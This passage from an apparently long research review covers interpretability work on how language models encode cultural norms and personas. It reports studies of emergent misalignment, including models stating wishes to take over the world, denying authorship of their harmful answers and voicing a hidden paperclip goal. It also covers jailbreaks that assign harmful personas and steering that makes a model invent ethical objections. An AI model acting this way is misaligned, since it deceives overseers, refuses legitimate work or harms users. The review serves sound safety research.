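The models adjusted too readily to false claims in the prompt. In Arif and colleagues' experiment, they gave worse advice when the prompt included a false custom than when it gave no cultural information. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, only 5–8% of answers matched the real one. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, 43% of Llama's answers, 60% of Gemma's and 91% of Qwen's matched the real one.

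To trace the effect, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the false claim. They focused on scenarios that the model had answered correctly when given only the country. With the false claim in the prompt, Llama's answers matched the real custom in these scenarios 25.5% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when the researchers blocked attention to the claim in every layer and to 66.0% when they blocked it only in layers 12 to 15. Gemma's results were similar.

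Arif and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its knowledge of the country but does not use it to check the claim. Blocking access to the claim in every layer is weak evidence for this, because a model that can't read the claim should answer much as it did before. Better evidence comes from blocking only four layers, since the model usually recovered the right answer even though earlier layers could still process the claim. It remains unclear how strongly the real custom is represented while the false one controls the answer. A signal of conflict between the claim and the country predicted whether the model would resist the claim only slightly better than chance in Llama and Gemma, and did better in Qwen.

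Further training on good advice for named countries improved the models' advice but made them less resistant to false claims. When the researchers added examples that corrected false claims, the models gave the right advice despite such claims 85–93% of the time, even for countries left out of the training. The added examples also reduced how often advice based on true statements matched the custom, by 5–7 percentage points. Such a model might also contradict a user who accurately describes a custom of their own community.

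### Cultural values on two axes

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to broad cultural values. Values are what people consider important, and a group can share values without enforcing a norm. Researchers often compare countries on two axes from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

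Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each axis in three post-trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using pairs of opposing choices that didn't mention any country.

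Steering along either axis moved the models along both. The researchers measured this with the ratio

$$E = \frac{|\text{change on the other axis}|}{|\text{change on the intended axis}|}$$

which would be 0 for independent axes. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across the three models. Combining steering with a detailed description of a country's values lowered the ratio to 0.53 in Llama but made less difference in the other models.

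In the tests by Gao and colleagues, steering often followed the option letters. This is less likely to have happened in the work by Dang and colleagues, who built their steering directions from the wording of the choices and assigned the letters at random.

The overlap may reflect real cultural patterns. Across countries, the two axes correlate at 0.474, so a country one standard deviation higher on one axis is on average about half a standard deviation higher on the other. The models' ratios are higher than this correlation, though the two are in different units. The dilemmas may also contribute, since both secular and self-expressive choices often favour individual freedom. Both directions could then partly represent a general preference for freedom, much as the directions for the six moral foundations partly overlap.

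Combining a country description with steering brought all three models closer to the target countries' survey results than either method did alone. But the descriptions were based on the survey's own averages, so a model could succeed by following the description, without any other information about Vietnam. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%.

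*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also finds that models' survey answers cluster near those of Western populations, but questions the usual explanation that their training data is Western. Three Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese text still scored high on self-expression values. The paper attributes the pattern more to the test, which consists of ten questions in English. Dang and colleagues used scenarios instead of direct questions, but kept the survey's ten topics and wrote the scenarios in English.

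### How the presentation of a case changes the computation

Context also includes details of the situation. Someone who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas and on versions of them that stressed the benefits of breaking a rule, described suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most changes made the models 5–15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act.

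The size of the change did not depend on how strictly a model followed rules in the original dilemmas. Models usually responded most to benefits, while the 132 people surveyed for comparison responded most to family ties. Sauter and Schirmer also report that steering can increase or decrease sensitivity to context, so how much a model weighs context may be partly separate from its starting judgement.

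In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined which neurons were most active on 54 prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that briefly describes what each neuron responds to. They labelled a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "harm", "duty" or "fairness", after removing misleading matches. They then ranked the neurons by activation, relative to each neuron's usual extremes.

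In every group of prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had an ethical label, but their ranking varied. The highest-ranked ethical neuron was typically third in 31 versions of the trolley problem, where diverting a trolley kills one person to save five, and ninth in the other dilemmas, policy questions and role-plays. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the wording of a case determines which family of features leads, and that the model then forms its answer within that frame. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation.

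The trolley prompts also provided a more controlled comparison. Fifteen versions changed how someone diverts the trolley, from a lever to a laser sensor or a military order. The other 16 kept the lever and changed who was on the tracks, such as strangers or a sibling. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the mechanism, but the ranking of the ethical neurons did not differ detectably between the two sets. The larger difference between trolley problems and other prompts could have many causes, because they differ in topic, length and the kind of answer requested.

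A neuron for levers may be active simply because the prompt mentions a lever. The activations included the model's own reply, so its wording could also have affected the ranking. The researchers collected one reply per prompt for each analysis and did not switch off any neurons. They present frame conditioning as a hypothesis. To test it, they could copy the activity of the mechanism-related neurons from one version into another (patching) and check whether the verdict changes.

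### Which kind of scale fits best

The evidence best fits a scale that adjusts by country but defaults to the norms of English-speaking countries. A fixed scale can't explain why naming a country changes the advice, or why the change is largest for countries whose names shift the activations most. The default is still strong enough to explain much of what Ramezani and Xu found, because their main test didn't name a country.

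These experiments do not rule out a separate scale for each country, because none of them trained a norm probe on one named country and tested it on another. Such a test would need acts that are polite in one country and rude in another, such as opening a present right away. The model would have one adjustable scale if an act's projection onto a single ethics direction changed sign with the country, and separate scales if each country needed its own probe. Ramezani and Xu propose a related study that would base ethics directions on judgements from different cultures.

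The question format would also need to vary. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether 21 models know how widely cultural norms apply. The models mostly applied norms too narrowly when giving a single answer and too widely when judging each culture separately.

These results make tests of personas harder to interpret. Arif and colleagues changed where a scene took place without giving the model a new persona, and its advice still changed. If a model gives different advice when it plays a Polish grandmother, it may have adopted her character or only inferred that the scene is in Poland. To tell these apart, a researcher could name the same country in every prompt and change only the persona.

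## How a persona sets which norms a model follows

If the persona account is right, changing the character a model plays can change the norms it follows, even when the setting stays the same.

### Many characters, then one

The most developed version of this idea is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah assembled from other writers' earlier proposals (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026).

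During pre-training, a model learns to predict text by and about a vast range of people, fictional characters and machines. Predicting what they say requires some model of what they know, want and would do. For example, when a base model continued a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it wrote that he gave her a lukewarm reference. Then, during post-training, developers train the model further on conversations in which a character called the Assistant answers a user. Marks and colleagues argue that this mainly refines the model's picture of that character and leaves its ability to simulate characters in place. If so, the courtesy users see is a trait of the Assistant character, just as rudeness is a trait of Sherlock Holmes.

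Some behaviour is easier to explain as the model simulating a character than as a product of post-training. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Nobody would have trained it to claim this, but a human shopkeeper might say it. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous AI in stories. However, these are selected anecdotes, and a model could reproduce human phrasing without simulating a whole person.

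The evidence from inside models is more systematic. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when people in ordinary text show those traits, and adding the features to a model's activations makes the Assistant show them too. The persona selection model is therefore compatible with the combined account as well as the strict persona account, since different characters could share one representation of rudeness and differ only in how rude they are.

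### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. They describe a range of views, three of which have different implications for norms.

| View | Where the model's aims come from | What this would mean for norms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only from the characters it simulates | The character's norms decide, apart from simple additions such as a content filter |
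| Router | Partly from a simple mechanism that chooses the character | Each reply fits some character's norms, but the choice of character may serve another purpose |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | From the model itself, which plays the Assistant like a role | The model could stop following norms when the role no longer serves its aims |

In an example of the router view, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads people even though neither character breaks the norm against lying.

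Some observations are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona account, in which a post-trained model only predicts what a character would say. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide whether they give it a probability problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. The text stops before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue the user's message. It wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model had no such preference in most of the 50 versions tested. The post-trained model also changes the subject when continuing a document on making anthrax, even though the document is not a conversation with the Assistant.

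The Assistant's values thus seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that its traits may carry over to other characters. But the result also fits the feature account, in which the model uses the same representations of harm whoever is speaking. A content filter is a third plausible explanation for refusals. Marks and colleagues report that post-training creates a few new features, often related to refusal, and Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 came mostly from post-training.

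### How researchers compute a persona vector

To study a character's traits inside a model, researchers use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a trait such as impoliteness, computed from text that the model writes itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

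1. Write one prompt that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite, such as a rude and a courteous character.
2. Have the model respond to the same questions under both prompts.
3. Have a second model score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
4. Average the activations over the words of each remaining response, then over the responses, and subtract the courteous average from the rude one.

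When steering, they scale the vector to a chosen fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, so a given strength is roughly comparable across models.

A base model doesn't take instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave it a description of a man called Alex and asked what Alex would do. They computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have formed even earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent examples. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but they could still steer the finished assistant, so its manners depend partly on directions that formed long before it was trained as an assistant.

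Different stages of post-training affected different traits. Training on example conversations weakened the impolite vector but not the other three. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The model may therefore learn courtesy by imitating courteous replies and learn to avoid harm mainly from comparisons. This order may not hold for other models. In Apertus-8B, the other model family the researchers studied, post-training weakened the vectors less overall.

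Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10. Both models were naturally resourceful and ethical when acting as agents, while impoliteness, sarcasm and sycophancy were steerable. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of 17 traits were desirable in conversations with patients. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable ones were.

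Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model follows the norms it was trained towards by default, and that steering acts mainly on traits that depart from those norms. The first conclusion is well supported for these two models. The second partly follows from the scoring, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points, however strongly its vector acts.

A vector computed from the Assistant's answers may also work less well for other characters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that models encode a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona they are playing, and that these differences affect probes and steering.

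### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, investigated where the Assistant lies among the other characters a model can play. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B a list of 275 roles, including teacher, consultant, ghost and demon. Five prompts and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per role. The researchers kept the answers that were in character and averaged their activations into a role vector $r_i$. They also averaged the activations from answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

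$$a = \overline{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

where $n$ is the number of roles that the model fully adopted.

The researchers chose this contrast, so on its own it would not show that the Assistant is special. But they also found a similar direction through principal component analysis of the role vectors, which did not use the default answers. In all three models, the main dimension along which characters differed ran from fantastical figures to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to one end. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, *calm* and *conscientious* were at one end and *flippant* and *bitter* were at the other. This suggests that much of the difference between the Assistant and other characters is in how they behave.

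Moving activations along the axis changed that conduct. Models steered away from the Assistant more often stopped identifying as AI systems. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The researchers also tested prompts that assign the model a harmful character to get forbidden help. These prompts worked 65–88% of the time without steering, and less often with steering towards the Assistant. In most cases the steered model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so steering does more than trigger refusals.

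Part of the axis already exists in base models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering led to completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, since post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human professionals.

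Models can also leave the Assistant's usual region without anyone intending it. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it during coding but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its nature. In a separate test, the further a model was from the Assistant in one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, distance from the Assistant does not determine which norms the new character follows. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

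To prevent drift, the researchers set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis, here scaled to length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - a \cdot \min(a \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum is 5, a projection of 7 stays the same and a projection of 2 rises to 5. Lu and colleagues called this activation capping and applied it to several neighbouring layers in Qwen and Llama. Capping reduced harmful answers to the character-assigning prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four ability tests. They compared many settings on these tests and reported the best, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. The prompts also cause misconduct by changing the model's character, and capping should prevent that kind of misconduct most easily.

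### A weaker Assistant in some languages

Lu and colleagues computed the axis only in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish.

Noise explains little of this difference. Two independent estimates of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969, and two estimates of the Swahili one had a cosine of 0.886. If the errors are unrelated, the true cosine between the languages is about

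$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

which is still far below the value for Spanish.

The model also seems to express the Assistant more weakly in languages with less text on the web. Its normal answers in these languages were further from the Assistant end of the English axis, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between position and the language's share of web pages. This might be simply because activations in those languages differ from English ones. But the distance between normal and role-played answers within each language, which is measured without the English axis, was also smaller where there was less text, with a correlation of 0.90.

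English was the only language in which ordinary answers were above the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set, so capping with that minimum would alter ordinary answers in the other 30. The choice of axis had a modest effect on the model's behavior. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English one.

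Chinese was an exception, with an axis that had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though the model's normal and role-played answers were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a Chinese developer may have trained the model to follow additional rules in Chinese, but they could not examine the training data. They also relied on machine translations that no human had checked, which may have been worse for the languages with the least text.

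A weaker Assistant persona could help explain why some models refuse harmful requests less reliably in less common languages. Kompella and Mahajan found such a gap in Sarvam-30B, but the model's signal for harm was weaker outside English, which could also explain the gap. Researchers would need to test the two explanations separately.

### Moral questionnaires answered in character

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much an assigned persona changes a model's stated moral views. They asked 15 models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer the 30 questions of a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times.

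If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average answer of persona $p$ to question $q$, the susceptibility of a model is the standard deviation of these averages across personas, averaged over the questions:

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q} \mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})$$

If half the personas answered 2 to every question and the other half answered 4, $S$ would be 1. The models scored between about 0.66 and 1.04. Ordinary characters therefore shifted the answers moderately, and villains and saints would presumably have shifted them more.

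The stability of repeated answers varied much more between models. For the same persona and question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.3 for the least stable models. Stability depended almost entirely on which company made the model, while susceptibility showed no clear pattern by company. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines stability and pre-training determines susceptibility. The inference about susceptibility is weak, because 15 models from six families are too few to rule out a family effect.

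These scores are also weak evidence about whether a persona changes the model's own evaluation of an act. The model is prompted for the character's opinion, and it could give that opinion accurately, as an author would, without changing any representation of right and wrong.

### When one kind of misconduct spreads

The best evidence for the persona account comes from models that nobody asked to play a character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

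Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested what else causes it. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

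| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answers in any of eight subjects, from health to mathematics | Broad misalignment |
| Correct answers in the same subjects | None |
| Incorrect answers, starting from a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Rewards for incorrect answers, with no examples to copy | Broad misalignment in many subjects |
| About 120 examples of secure code, after insecure code | Misalignment almost disappears |

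The model without safety training suggests that the bad examples did more than erase the habit of refusing. If that were their only effect, a model that had never learned to refuse should already have been broadly misaligned. This model had a few narrow faults before the further training, but it became broadly misaligned only afterwards.

Marks and colleagues explain the spread as an inference from act to character. The arithmetic matches Bigelow and colleagues' formula for prompting and steering. Each training example multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by how many times likelier a malicious character is than a decent one to give that reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, that a malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of all programs, and that a decent one leaves such a flaw in one program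 in 1,000. A single flawed program then raises the odds of malice from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of about 83%. A malicious character would also recommend bank robbery, so the model's answers about money change too.

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, both programmers would write it, so the reply is not evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment, even though the model learns from the same code. Developers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

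This calculation is an idealisation. Marks and colleagues think post-training can teach a model new things as well as update its beliefs about a character.

### OpenAI's persona features

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pre-training data. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad examples, steered with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

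The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on prompts that try to get forbidden help by assigning a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, which makes sense if bad advice can come from someone joking as well as from a villain. After training that rewarded bad answers, some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

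Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that the breadth of the change points to a persona that already existed. Training on insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the model must already be able to produce such answers. The training makes them accessible by moving the model's activations along a persona direction. The paper also cites evidence that a direction representing how much a model likes a task tracks the current persona's preferences.

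The feature account can also explain some of this. Suppose post-training links a representation of wrongness to a tendency not to act, and training on bad examples reverses the link. Misconduct of every kind would then increase. Inoculation prompting would also work, because writing a flaw the user requested isn't wrong, so the examples wouldn't reverse the link. The account explains the sarcasm features and the personas named in the reasoning less well. It also doesn't predict that different features would cause different kinds of misconduct. In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors.

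### Whether there is one evil character

If fine-tuning selects a single malicious character, that character's behaviour should be consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. They asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI system or a description of a misaligned one fitted it better.

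| Training material | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code, security or legal material | 0% | 65–97% |

Models in the second row also did not usually identify their harmful answers as their own. When the model trained on insecure code had to choose which of two answers it had given, it chose correctly 14% of the time when its answer was harmful and 97% of the time when its answer was harmless.

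Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different material produces different versions of the misaligned persona. In a preliminary analysis, they found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and for the model's assessment of itself, so training might change one without the other. But a deceitful character would also call itself aligned and deny its actions. A character who hides flaws in code might well be deceitful, so the results in the second row don't rule out a coherent villain.

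In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that training on harmful examples damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They trained four models on insecure code and separate copies on secure code, then had them answer the moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 personas.

| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code |
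|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4o's answers at 0 or 5 (19% before training) | 73% | 48% |
| Average loss of stability in repeated answers, four models | 75% | 60% |

The misaligned models kept their general abilities. None scored detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and the misaligned GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a simple task with the same answer format. But most of the loss of stability also occurred after training on harmless code, so much of it may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

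Costa and Vicente also found that the personas' average answers differed from one another by 70% more, on average. This fits poorly with a theory about losing distinctions between characters. They interpret it as a loss of nuance, in which characters agree or disagree completely instead of by degrees.

Their evidence from activations comes from Qwen3-235B. They recorded one activation for each of 1,000 personas at the end of the prompt and measured how many directions carried the variation between them:

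$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4, while two directions that carry 90% and 10% of the variance give about 1.2. Moving every persona equally far towards evil would not change the value. Training on insecure code lowered the value in the last layer by 10.5%, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code.

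Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point. The last layers are used to predict the next word, so a model that began more of its replies in the same way would show a similar drop even if its representations of the characters were intact. Measuring activations in the middle of the replies would help distinguish between these explanations.

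Costa and Vicente accept that collapse can happen alongside a shift to a darker character, and they add that their misaligned models answered the questionnaire differently from models told to play a toxic character. They suggest training a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep its original answers when playing each persona. If the Assistant still became malicious, the shift in character would not require a collapse. If the misalignment disappeared, that would suggest that it depends on damage to the model's other characters. Selecting a new persona for the Assistant should not require that damage.

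## What stays the same when the persona changes

A model playing a villain may still represent cruelty as wrong and have the character act against that judgement, or it may represent cruelty as good. Its answers could be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can find a direction for wrongness in the model's activations while it speaks as the Assistant, then measure the same direction while it speaks as another character.

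### A direction for what the speaker prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Preferences differ from norms, since people can dislike long division without thinking it wrong. But preferences affect whether someone follows a norm, and the experiment is the closest yet to a direct comparison of the three accounts.

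The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B, a post-trained model from Google, pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to do. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, stories and requests for help with fraud. They computed each task's utility from these choices. The more reliably the model picks a task, the higher its utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of each task's prompt, and called the resulting direction the preference vector.

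The vector's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the training data left out all tasks on the same topic. A probe on a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the activations contain more than a description of the task.

The researchers trained the probe only on data from the Assistant, then gave Gemma prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in other people's suffering. The probe predicted all six personas' choices better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which should not happen if it had learned only the Assistant's tastes. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions. Probes trained on the other personas also beat this baseline for every persona they had not seen.

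The sharing between personas is only partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, and each probe's predictions were skewed towards the preferences of the persona it came from.

In a second test, Gilg and colleagues compared 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics. They supplied replies that carried out each request and applied the probe at the end of the reply. Under the Assistant, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. Under Kross, they scored 1.15 higher. The text-encoding model's probe scored harmful exchanges lower under both personas, by 3.23 under the Assistant and 1.01 under Kross. The gap reversed only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both points in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, it narrowed without reversing.

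Steering affected every persona in Gemma. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Across the six personas, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 5% at the most negative strength to about 95% at the most positive. The Kross persona chose harmless tasks when steered towards them.

### How one direction can serve opposite tastes

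The preference vector may represent something like "favoured by whoever is speaking". Suppose a model has one number, $n$, for whether people approve of a task and another, $f$, for how much the speaker favours it. Suppose also that the persona sets the relation between them, with $f = n$ for the Assistant and $f = -n$ for Kross.

| A harmful task | Assistant | Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, $n$ | −1 | −1 |
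| Speaker's favour, $f$ | −1 | +1 |
| Effect of raising $n$ by 1 | More likely to choose it | Less likely to choose it |
| Effect of raising $f$ by 1 | More likely to choose it | More likely to choose it |

The preference vector behaves like $f$. Its readings change with the persona, but steering with it pushes every persona's choices the same way. This is evidence that personas share some of the machinery for choosing, and against a version of the persona account in which each character's machinery is entirely separate. It doesn't show that they share a fixed norm, because the model could compute $f$ either from an approval value that stays the same, as the combined account predicts, or directly from what it knows about Kross.

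The steering result could also mislead someone looking for norms. A direction that makes an act more likely in every persona matches the feature account's prediction, but it may represent only that the speaker favours the act.

Steering in open-ended conversation fits this interpretation. In the examples Gilg and colleagues give, the positive direction made Kross more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. It did raise the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65% at the strongest setting, and it sometimes led the Assistant to turn down work as beneath it.

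The vector also affects what the Assistant says about ethics. In one scenario, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Positive steering on the improper detail made the model less likely to object. In versions where the detail was harmless, negative steering on it made the model invent an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered another part of the prompt. A model's stated objections may therefore depend partly on how much the speaker favours the task.

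The vector might instead represent what the prompt calls for. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering made Kross choose tasks his prompt told him to despise, but marking a harmless task as the one called for would have the same effect. Better evidence against this possibility comes from eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned into different characters. These models needed no persona prompt, and a probe from the original assistant still predicted their preferences better than the assistant's utilities did.

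The result was different in Qwen, which the researchers fine-tuned into a sadist. Probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05, and steering with the vector did not produce a comparable effect. The shared preferences in Gemma might be typical of smaller models, or of characters that a model adopts from a prompt.

### Facts under role-play

A persona that changes what a model treats as good might also change what the model treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical characters from past periods. For each character, they compared false claims the character would have believed with false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have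 believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

The researchers trained a linear probe on plain true and false statements. They rescaled its score $s$ so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

$$t = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

They also tested the model's commitment to a claim by writing the claim as the model's own statement, replying that many experts disagree, and recording whether the model defended it. They used a separate question to test whether the model reasoned from the claim.

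The researchers compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers in the character's voice. The second, called Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character and then to describe itself as that character. The third produced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

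| Training | Rise in $t$ for false claims | Claims defended | Answers that reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first kind of training made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but it hardly changed the truth readings. When challenged, these models often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. They did not withdraw every challenged claim, since they defended 65% of the true claims their character would have accepted. Prompting alone also changed the model's output much more than what it represented as true.

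Emergent misalignment had a larger effect, even though the Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the standard test questions. The readings rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators, and barely changed for neutral falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already represents, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

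The comparison is not exact, because the first two rows concern outdated beliefs while the third concerns harmful falsehoods, and the third row's 0.28 comes from the categories that rose most. In a separate comparison, the researchers matched the amount of training, and emergent misalignment still had the larger effect. They also note that emergent misalignment turned the truth direction, leaving a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. Open Character Training turned the direction further, to 0.40, but raised the readings less, so the amount of turning is a poor measure of how deeply a model's beliefs have changed.

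### Why truth is only a proxy for norms

A character can break norms without disputing any facts. An embezzler may know exactly what the law says and how colleagues would react. So truth readings that stay the same across personas don't show whether the model's evaluation of embezzlement changed.

Facts should also be easier than norms to keep stable across personas, because whether light needs an aether does not depend on who is speaking. Whether a joke is acceptable does depend on the company, so a model that judged the same joke differently as a bishop and as a sailor might be tracking both groups' norms correctly.

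The statements praising perpetrators are closer to norms, but the probe was trained on plain facts. A high probe score on them could mean that the model represents the praise as true, or only as something the speaker would plausibly say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

Truth probes could still help, because some claims about norms are factual. Probing "Most people at this dinner would disapprove of the joke" tests whether the model recognizes the norm, while probing "There is nothing wrong with the joke" comes closer to testing whether it endorses the norm. If the combined account is right, a rude persona should leave the probe's reading for the first statement unchanged, even if it raises the reading for the second.

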